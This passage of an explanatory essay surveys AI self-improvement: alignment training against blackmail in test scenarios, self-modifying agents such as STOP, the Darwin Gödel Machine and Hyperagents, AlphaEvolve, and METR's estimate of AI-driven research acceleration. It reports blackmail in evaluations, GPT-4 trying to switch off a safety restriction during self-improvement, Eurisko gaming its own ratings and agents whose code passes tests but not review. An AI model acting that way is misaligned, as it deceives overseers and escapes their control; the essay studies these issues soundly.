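| The same, in a larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little. To get examples with better reasoning, the researchers told the model writing them to think carefully about honesty and rules, then deleted that instruction before training. Conversations in which the model advised a person about a dilemma worked just as well with a twenty-eighth of the material, even though the model did not face the dilemma itself.

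The difference was clearer in an automated audit that covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. The copy trained on advice did best there. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

Training material that resembled the test even less also helped. The researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act) and on stories about AIs behaving well. None of the stories targeted blackmail, but training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

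These results don't cleanly separate the effect of reasons from that of drills, because the advice was also more carefully prepared. Claude had rewritten every piece of advice to fit the constitution, and without that last revision the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Advising someone about a dilemma is also much like facing one, so the transfer resembles that from the detective game to the motor-racing case. Behaviour still depended on superficial details. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

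Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for ways to train away ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, all ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the agents had a verifier.

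In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey is gloomier about ordinary practice at Anthropic. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's overall judgement rather than the result of one experiment, and it is compatible with the success of the advice. Kutasov and colleagues found their best material by trying many versions and don't fully understand why some of it works, so a developer facing a different kind of misbehaviour may have to repeat much of that search.

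## Agents that rewrite their own code

A program can search for better training methods, and it can also search for improvements to its own code. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, tried this around 1980 with a program called Eurisko. It worked from heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "look at extreme cases". Eurisko stored these in the same form as the ideas it studied, so it could use its heuristics to change its heuristics. It designed fleets that won a national space-war game tournament two years running. But one heuristic gained a high rating by adding its own name to the list of creators of other successful heuristics, and Eurisko eventually stopped making discoveries. Lenat concluded that the program knew too little about the world and began supplying that knowledge by hand. Newer systems start from language models, which already have much of it.

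### The Self-Taught Optimizer

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short program called an improver, which takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve. They scored each improver by the average score of the solutions it produced on sample tasks, and used the version from each round as the improver in the next.

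The sample task was a puzzle about strings of ten 0s and 1s. Each string is labeled by whether certain hidden positions contain an odd or even number of 1s, but some labels are wrong. The solution has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score rose over three rounds of self-improvement. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it fell, and only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. GPT-3.5's ideas were often reasonable but badly implemented, so a loop like this may make results worse unless the model can program well enough.

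GPT-4 never saw the puzzle while rewriting the improver, so it could not tailor the code to that puzzle. To test whether the gains extended to other tasks, Zelikman and colleagues tried one of the better improvers on five new ones.

| New task | Original improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a set of logical conditions | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| The same puzzle with no wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
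| Dividing a network in two | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| A string problem from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

Here an improvement procedure got better, and the gain carried over to other problems, which rarely happened in the human training programmes. But all five tasks are short programming problems that a computer can score, so the gain carried over only between fairly similar problems.

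Scoring by computer also had problems. In an early version of the puzzle, measured accuracy exceeded 1,000% because the rewritten code returned its answers in an unexpected layout. In 10,000 attempts to improve the improver, GPT-4 tried to switch off a safety restriction 0.42% of the time, typically giving efficiency as the reason.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Self-Taught Optimizer keeps one improver at a time, so a bad change can spoil every later round. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by keeping an archive of agents. Each agent is a language model plus the code that instructs it, gives it tools and handles its answers, and only the code changes. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin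 Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that have high scores and few children.
2. A separate model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks, and then more if it does well enough.
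5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−10(*a* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + *n*), where *a* is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is its number of working children. An agent that solved half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After four children its weight falls to 0.1, only about twice the weight of a childless agent that solved 20% of its tasks. Weak agents therefore still have a real chance of being useful later.

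The first agent could run commands, but it could only view or overwrite whole files. Its descendants added tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short passages. They also began to retry when a solution changed only the test files, and to have a model choose the best of several attempts.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in open-source software, had risen from 20% to 50%. The best open-source agent designed by people got 51% on the same tasks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. A smaller gain on the full set was likely, as with the ReflectED trials, because this agent was the top scorer on a small test. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

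### What self-modification and the archive added

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

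When the original agent made all the changes, it still added 19 points on SWE-bench. So nearly two-thirds of the full system's 30-point gain didn't require the agent making the changes to get better. Letting the agents modify themselves added the other 11 points. There is more direct evidence that the agents had become better at modifying code: 51% of new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 33% when the original agent made the changes.

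The full system cost more than twice as much to run as the version without self-modification, so extra computing may explain some of its lead. But the cheaper version's gains tapered off early, which suggests that running it for longer would not have closed the gap. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the result there was not a fluke.

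The archive mattered at least as much. The best SWE-bench agent had ancestors that scored worse than their parents, and a system that built only on its current best agent would have discarded them. People face the same problem when a better method slows them down at first. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

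### Transfer to other models and languages

Code written for one model might not help another. To test this, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the first agent and the best agent with different models.

| Test | New model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
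| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

*Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents* concludes that the improvements work across models. The evidence is convincing for SWE-bench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained even more than the model used in the search, but not for Polyglot, where the Claude models gained just over one point. The Polyglot search used o3-mini, which scored only 14.2% with the starting agent, less than half of what the Claude models scored with the same code. The search may mostly have found ways around problems specific to o3-mini.

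The gains transferred fairly well within programming. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent developed on Polyglot. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, with the best Polyglot agent scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20%. An agent developed only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one developed on exercises in all the languages.

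The Darwin Gödel Machine also depends on transfer from solving programming tasks to improving an agent. This transfer is plausible because changing an agent's code is itself a programming task, whereas n-back training lacked this kind of overlap with the abilities it was meant to improve.

### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

Getting better at programming helps an agent edit its own code, but getting better at other tasks, such as writing poetry, would not. The Darwin Gödel Machine also finds its next improvement by following fixed instructions that its designers wrote for programming.

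*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) made this step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, one that does the task and one that changes the program, including itself. The second part started with little more than an instruction to modify any of the code. The researchers ran the system on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the scoring rule used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores from five runs on test tasks the agents had not seen. Higher scores are better.

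| Version | Paper decisions | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.06 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents, editing procedure fixed | 0 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0 | 0.12 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The starting scores of 0 make the progress look larger than it was. The starting agent got 0 on judging papers because its answers were not in the required form. Part of the improvement was learning to answer in that form, and the rest was a rise to 71% from about 49%, the accuracy of accepting nearly every paper. Hyperagents also did not do significantly better than the system that people had adapted by hand, but nobody had to adapt them.

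Some of the changes resemble good study habits. Hyperagents began to record each version's score and what had gone wrong, whereas the students who learned painters' styles had no such records. One note recorded that version 55 was accurate but too harsh, and another that version 66 accepted 94% of papers because the previous change had overcorrected.

### Whether the better procedure carried over

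To test this, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved hyperagents from those two tasks to a new one, grading solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze the part that makes changes and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader.

| What the researchers transferred | Median improvement in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Only the part that does the task | 0.10 |
| Only the part that makes changes | 0.62 |
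| Both parts | 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the improved way of making changes. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine brought no such benefit. Of all these experiments, this is the clearest case of a learner getting better at learning something new, and none of the human trials measured this as directly.

But the graders also started from 0 because their answers were in the wrong form, so a procedure that had only learned to fix this first would do very well on the test. The gain was smaller when the grader already worked. After 200 rounds, a transferred procedure raised the accuracy of an expert-built grader from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full set of problems. The researchers did not report how much an untrained procedure would have improved the same grader.

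The evidence that gains accumulate from one run to the next is weaker. After 200 rounds of self-modification, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those starting from nothing reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience seems to have sped up their early progress more than it raised their final scores. If learning had compounded, the lead should have grown. Improvement also levelled off within a few hundred rounds in all these experiments, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

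### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training Gemini

These experiments improve the code around a model but not the model itself. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models, has had a small effect on how Google trains those models. It keeps a database of programs, has Gemini propose changes to them, scores the results automatically and builds on the best. It works on programs that people give it, not on its own code.

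Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the calculation took up only about a twentieth of training time, so even making it instantaneous would have shortened training by only about 5%. Another of AlphaEvolve's programs, which assigns work to machines in Google's data centres, recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. These percentages are small, but they apply to very large bills. AlphaEvolve also cut the time experts spend on such calculations from weeks to days.

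A 1% saving in training time doesn't by itself lead to larger savings. If AlphaEvolve found another 1% every year, training would take about 10% less time after ten years. For the gains to accelerate, the models trained with each saving would have to find bigger savings than their predecessors did.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a one-year update, describes wider use of the system but gives no new figure for Gemini's training. Google now regularly uses the system to design its AI chips. It also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory, work that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, so there may be more to gain where engineers have done less optimization. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to an announcement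 by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

### Do agents need metacognition of their own?

Before most of these results, Liu and van der Schaar argued that fixed learning loops designed by people would hold agents back. They divide the metacognition that agents need into three components. Metacognitive knowledge is understanding one's own abilities, the task and the available ways of learning. Planning is deciding what to learn and how. Evaluation is judging how well the learning went and using that judgement to change the next plan. An athlete taking up a new sport might know that she has good endurance but poor agility, plan drills to suit, and look for a coach when practising alone stops helping.

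Liu and van der Schaar judge an agent by who makes the decisions while it learns, so an agent can do more than follow instructions even if people programmed it to reflect. By that standard, hyperagents have some of each component. They keep notes on past versions, which are a kind of knowledge, and use them to plan changes and work out why a change failed. But they can't choose which tasks to learn, which is half of planning.

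The results support one of the argument's two main predictions, that a fixed loop will fail in new domains unless people keep adjusting it. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0 on both new tasks until its designers rewrote its instructions. The other prediction is that a fixed loop will suit an agent less and less as the agent improves. Progress levelled off early when the original agent made all the changes, which fits this prediction, but other explanations are possible.

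Giving an agent more control doesn't always help. In one experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The agents reinvented several well-known search methods and raised the average score on the two tasks from 0.43 to 0.49, but the researchers' own rule scored 0.53. None of these differences was statistically significant. Hyperagents also had more metacognition than the earlier systems, but it wasn't enough to keep them improving.

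They may have levelled off because of what they could not change.

| Component | Self-Taught Optimizer | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Choice of version to build on | Fixed (always the latest) | Fixed | Fixed, except in one experiment |
| Instructions for finding improvements | Editable | Fixed | Editable |
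| Code that makes the changes | Editable | Editable | Editable |

Keeping the scoring fixed makes sense because an agent that could edit its own tests could raise its score by making them easier, much as Eurisko's heuristic raised its rating by claiming credit. But agents eventually have little left to learn from a fixed set of tasks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest generating new tasks as the agents improve, which would require a way to check that the new tasks are worth learning and that their scores can be trusted.

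Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept the model fixed mainly because training one takes so much computing power. They point out that an agent could in principle rewrite the code that trains its own model, but they left this for later.

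## AI developers that use AI to build the next AI

Hyperagents and similar systems rewrite the code around a fixed model. At the leading AI companies, models also help write the code that trains their successors and run the experiments used to develop it. Anthropic has published figures on how much its models contribute, and METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 investigating how much they have sped up the company's work.

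### Anthropic's figures

By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines regardless of quality.

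Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If it takes up half of the engineer's week and becomes eight times as fast, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of a week, so the engineer is about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even instantaneous coding would only double the engineer's speed. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because people there can't review code as fast as engineers and Claude now produce it.

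Other figures measure work that is closer to research. With each new release, Anthropic gives the model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the original program is, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training. At Google, AlphaEvolve made one calculation used in training 23% faster, but this reduced training time by only 1%.

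Anthropic also tested whether models can choose what to do next. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to propose the next step after seeing only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

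The researcher had made a weak choice in all of these cases. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second, it would beat researchers overall only if they chose poorly more than two-thirds of the time.

In another experiment, Claude agents ran a whole project on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, closing 23% of the gap would mean reaching about 65%, and closing 97% about 79%. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written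 the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

### Why self-reports mislead

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

A 2025 METR trial shows how wrong such estimates can be. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Students misjudge study methods in much the same way.

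One possible reason is that an agent's code can look finished when it isn't. When METR ran an agent on a few of the same tasks, the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025). A developer who sees a working program appear in minutes may not count the time needed to make it acceptable.

The trial's result is a reason for caution about self-reports, but the trial used tools from early 2025, so it is not a guide to how useful AI is now. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a follow-up with about 40 developers. The new data in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggested that newer models do speed developers up, but some developers had declined to take part or had held back tasks, which made the method unreliable. If they held back the tasks they most wanted AI's help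 with, the follow-up would understate the benefit.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier staff survey, concluding that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

### METR's assessment

METR's later investigation drew on much more than surveys. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team did work equivalent to two and a half full-time staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

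METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale.

| METR's estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
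| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. It could also mean that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

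METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times what it was, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

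Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

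The redactions matter most for judging whether the acceleration will continue. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. The public therefore has METR's judgement but little of the reasoning behind it.

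Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

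### When a feedback loop sustains itself

A company can improve its models twice as fast as before without each improvement speeding up the next. Cunningham and colleagues work out when gains would keep accelerating without extra inputs. They use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. For example, if 1% more fertiliser raises a harvest by 0.3%, the elasticity is 0.3.

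The model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers find ways to train an equally capable AI with less computing power. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train an AI to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700.

Existing training methods can directly make new ones easier to find, because researchers have more to build on, or harder, because researchers have already found the easy ones. Better methods also yield more capable AI, which helps to find still better methods. The strength of this core feedback loop is the elasticity of capabilities to efficiency multiplied by the elasticity of discoveries to capabilities. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the direct effect and the strength of the loop add up to more than 1.

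Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.5%. It also raises AI capabilities by 2%, and each 1% rise in capabilities raises the rate of discovery by 0.2%, which adds another 0.4%. The rate of discovery then rises by a total of 0.9% for each 1% rise in efficiency, so the percentage growth rate of efficiency gradually falls. If AI became more useful to researchers and the 0.2% rose to 0.3%, the total would be 1.1% and the growth rate would rise, even with no more staff or computers.

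The table shows how the growth rate would change as efficiency rose, as a percentage of the starting rate.

| Total elasticity | Efficiency 10 times as high | Efficiency 1,000 times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (direct effect only) | 32% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 79% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 126% | 200% |

When the total is below 1, efficiency keeps rising without a ceiling, but by a smaller percentage each year. In the toy sum, by contrast, a *k* below 1 does limit total progress. A loop can therefore help a great deal without being self-sustaining, as the difference between 0.5 and 0.9 shows.

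*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* discusses a simpler case in which AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If training methods become twice as efficient, the chips can do twice as much research work. But twice as many workers usually make fewer than twice as many discoveries, because they duplicate each other's work. Suppose they make 1.5 times as many. Growth then accelerates only if doubling efficiency makes further percentage gains less than 1.5 times as hard to find.

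### Calibrating the condition

To quantify their condition, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which would mean that a given percentage increase in effort produces an equal percentage increase in efficiency. They also estimate from past models that gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index requires about 15% more efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must therefore make research about 15% more productive, which would be enough to gain the next point.

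They estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain is about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen about ninefold.

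The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Research also needs computing power as well as people's time, so when staff work faster, research speeds up by less than their own work does.

But the 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort has still only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. The threshold could also be higher than 15% if research effort is now growing much faster than the calibration assumes. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

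The return per point may also be rising, which an average would not show. If each of the first eight points had raised productivity by 3% and each of the last eight by 15%, the total increase would still be roughly fourfold, and the average would be below the threshold even though the latest points had reached it. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, and their calculation does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

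### Narrow and broad capabilities

The core feedback loop depends only on the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as opposed to the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. A model might become far better at finding efficient algorithms while improving slowly at running a business or caring for patients. They think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely at first in narrow capabilities than in broad ones, with most of the gains in fields where computers can check the results, such as software, games and mathematics.

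METR's figures cover well-specified tasks, so progress on those tasks could double while progress elsewhere changes less. A narrow acceleration could still become broad later, for example if a system searching for ways to raise benchmark scores discovered how models could learn from far fewer examples.

A narrow acceleration could be brief. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training about 1.8 times as efficient overall, and however much the process improves, training can become at most twice as efficient. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, the best possible version is only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of short burst of progress a growth spurt. They expect AI to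 help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing a new kind of model.

### Harder ideas, scarce computing power and missing data

The main historical argument against self-sustaining acceleration comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues cite its evidence that the direct effect of existing technology on new discoveries is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken ever more research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find that the direct effect is not enough on its own to sustain acceleration. But unlike a better variety of wheat, a better algorithm can increase the supply of researchers, so AI might still sustain it.

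In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On the economists' scale, that estimate would mean that each point raises research productivity by 1.5% to 3%, so 16 points would have raised it by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6. Naam published this in September, before METR's assessment, and acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

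Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects that agents are good at improving one score at a time, while the best researchers make many changes work together without making the model worse at other things. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents, because one researcher can direct three or four well, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and copies of the same model tend to propose similar ideas.

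This argument is strongest while people assign the work. If agents learned to choose good projects themselves, a company would no longer need a person to think of each task, although its agents might still duplicate one another's ideas.

More researchers, human or artificial, may not help much without more computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. If every new idea needs its own large experiment, most of the ideas from a tenfold increase would have to wait for computing power. But researchers could progress much faster with the same computers if better judgement let them skip most experiments. One study tried to estimate how far labour can replace computing power in AI research, but its results were inconclusive.

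Some methods also help only in larger training runs. In the most extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, capability is the size of the training run multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, but efficiency beyond the size of the run has no effect. If both are 10, capability is 100, and raising efficiency to 100 changes nothing unless the run also grows. Progress is probably less constrained than that, but growing computing power may have contributed more to past gains from new methods than it appears. Further growth in computing power depends on money, electricity and local politics. Opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

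Data may be another limit. Much of what looks like progress in algorithms may come from better training data. Filtering poor text out of a training set probably gives a one-time gain. But AI could also help build new tasks for reinforcement learning, and developers are only beginning to learn how to build these tasks well.

### The case for acceleration

Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through flashes of genius. Big ideas arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this kind of work. If people only set directions, each person could oversee much more of this work than before. Anthropic also suspects that models will acquire research judgement, as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked. These points support a large speed-up, but not necessarily a self-sustaining one, because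 the work left to people could still limit progress.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes a more quantitative case. It starts from METR's estimate that overall progress has doubled and infers how much AI must be speeding up researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its redacted evidence.

Overall progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods. If each contributed half and only methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the speed-up in methods. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour has sped up, labour must have sped up by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times.

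Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster, so AI must help more and more just to keep progress at twice its old pace. Cotra concludes that researchers may now be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI, though this is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which fits the estimate, but self-reports have been wrong before.

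Cotra writes that if the speed-up continues to compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The inference about researchers is reasonable if METR's estimates are right. The extrapolation is weaker, because it assumes that the help from AI will keep growing faster than the problems get harder. Mowshowitz, a blogger who also expects rapid acceleration, notes that bottlenecks could still appear or the estimates could be wrong.

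### Why faster progress need not sustain itself

METR's estimate and the economists' calculation can both be right. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its earlier pace while the company kept adding staff and computers. Training compute grew no faster than before, but its growth still contributed to progress. Self-sustaining acceleration would require the pace to keep rising without any such growth.

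On Cotra's figures, if labour and computing power matter equally, researchers who work ten times as fast make research as a whole only about three times as productive. That gain averages about 7% per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, roughly half of the 15% threshold. The models behind the tenfold estimate probably score higher than Opus 4.8, which would make the average lower still. So researchers could speed up this much and the loop could still fail to sustain itself, unless the return on the latest points is well above the average or the true threshold is lower.

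*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. Burtsev divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which progress gets harder. The result works much like *k* in the toy sum, since the effect of an extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next only if the result is above 1. In the basic version of the model, a bigger research budget speeds up progress without changing this number, so rapid progress doesn't prove that there is a self-amplifying loop.

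As in the toy sum, a self-amplifying loop can look like ordinary progress at first. If the number is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an extra improvement grows by at most 20% per cycle, however large the research budget. The loop may stop amplifying later, when the remaining problems become too hard.

Looking at one company may also miss part of the feedback. Suppose there are two similar companies, and each improvement leads to a further improvement 0.7 times as large at the company that made it and one 0.4 times as large at its rival. Neither company's loop would sustain itself alone, but the two together would, because the total of 1.1 is greater than 1. Anthropic's redactions, made to avoid accelerating other developers, are an attempt to limit this spread.

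To judge how strong the loop is, researchers would need to know how much each new model adds to research when staff and computing power stay the same, and whether that contribution rises faster than the work gets harder. More benchmark scores won't settle this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps using AI agents in place of some people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both, but their answers might be no more reliable than those of the developers in METR's trial.

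## Whether human limits say anything about machines

Most of the human training programmes improved what people practised, and none clearly produced learning that kept getting faster. How far this should lower expectations of AI depends on what limited people. Eliezer Yudkowsky blames the human brain, which people can't redesign. François Chollet, Robin Hanson and Ted Chiang, for different reasons, expect machines to face similar limits.

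### Yudkowsky: people can't redesign their brains

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts, mostly from late 2008, in which Yudkowsky argued with Hanson, an economist, about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Yudkowsky starts from the layers of work behind any achievement. An engineer who builds a bridge uses knowledge about gravity, which people gained through science and mathematics. They developed those methods with brains that natural selection produced.

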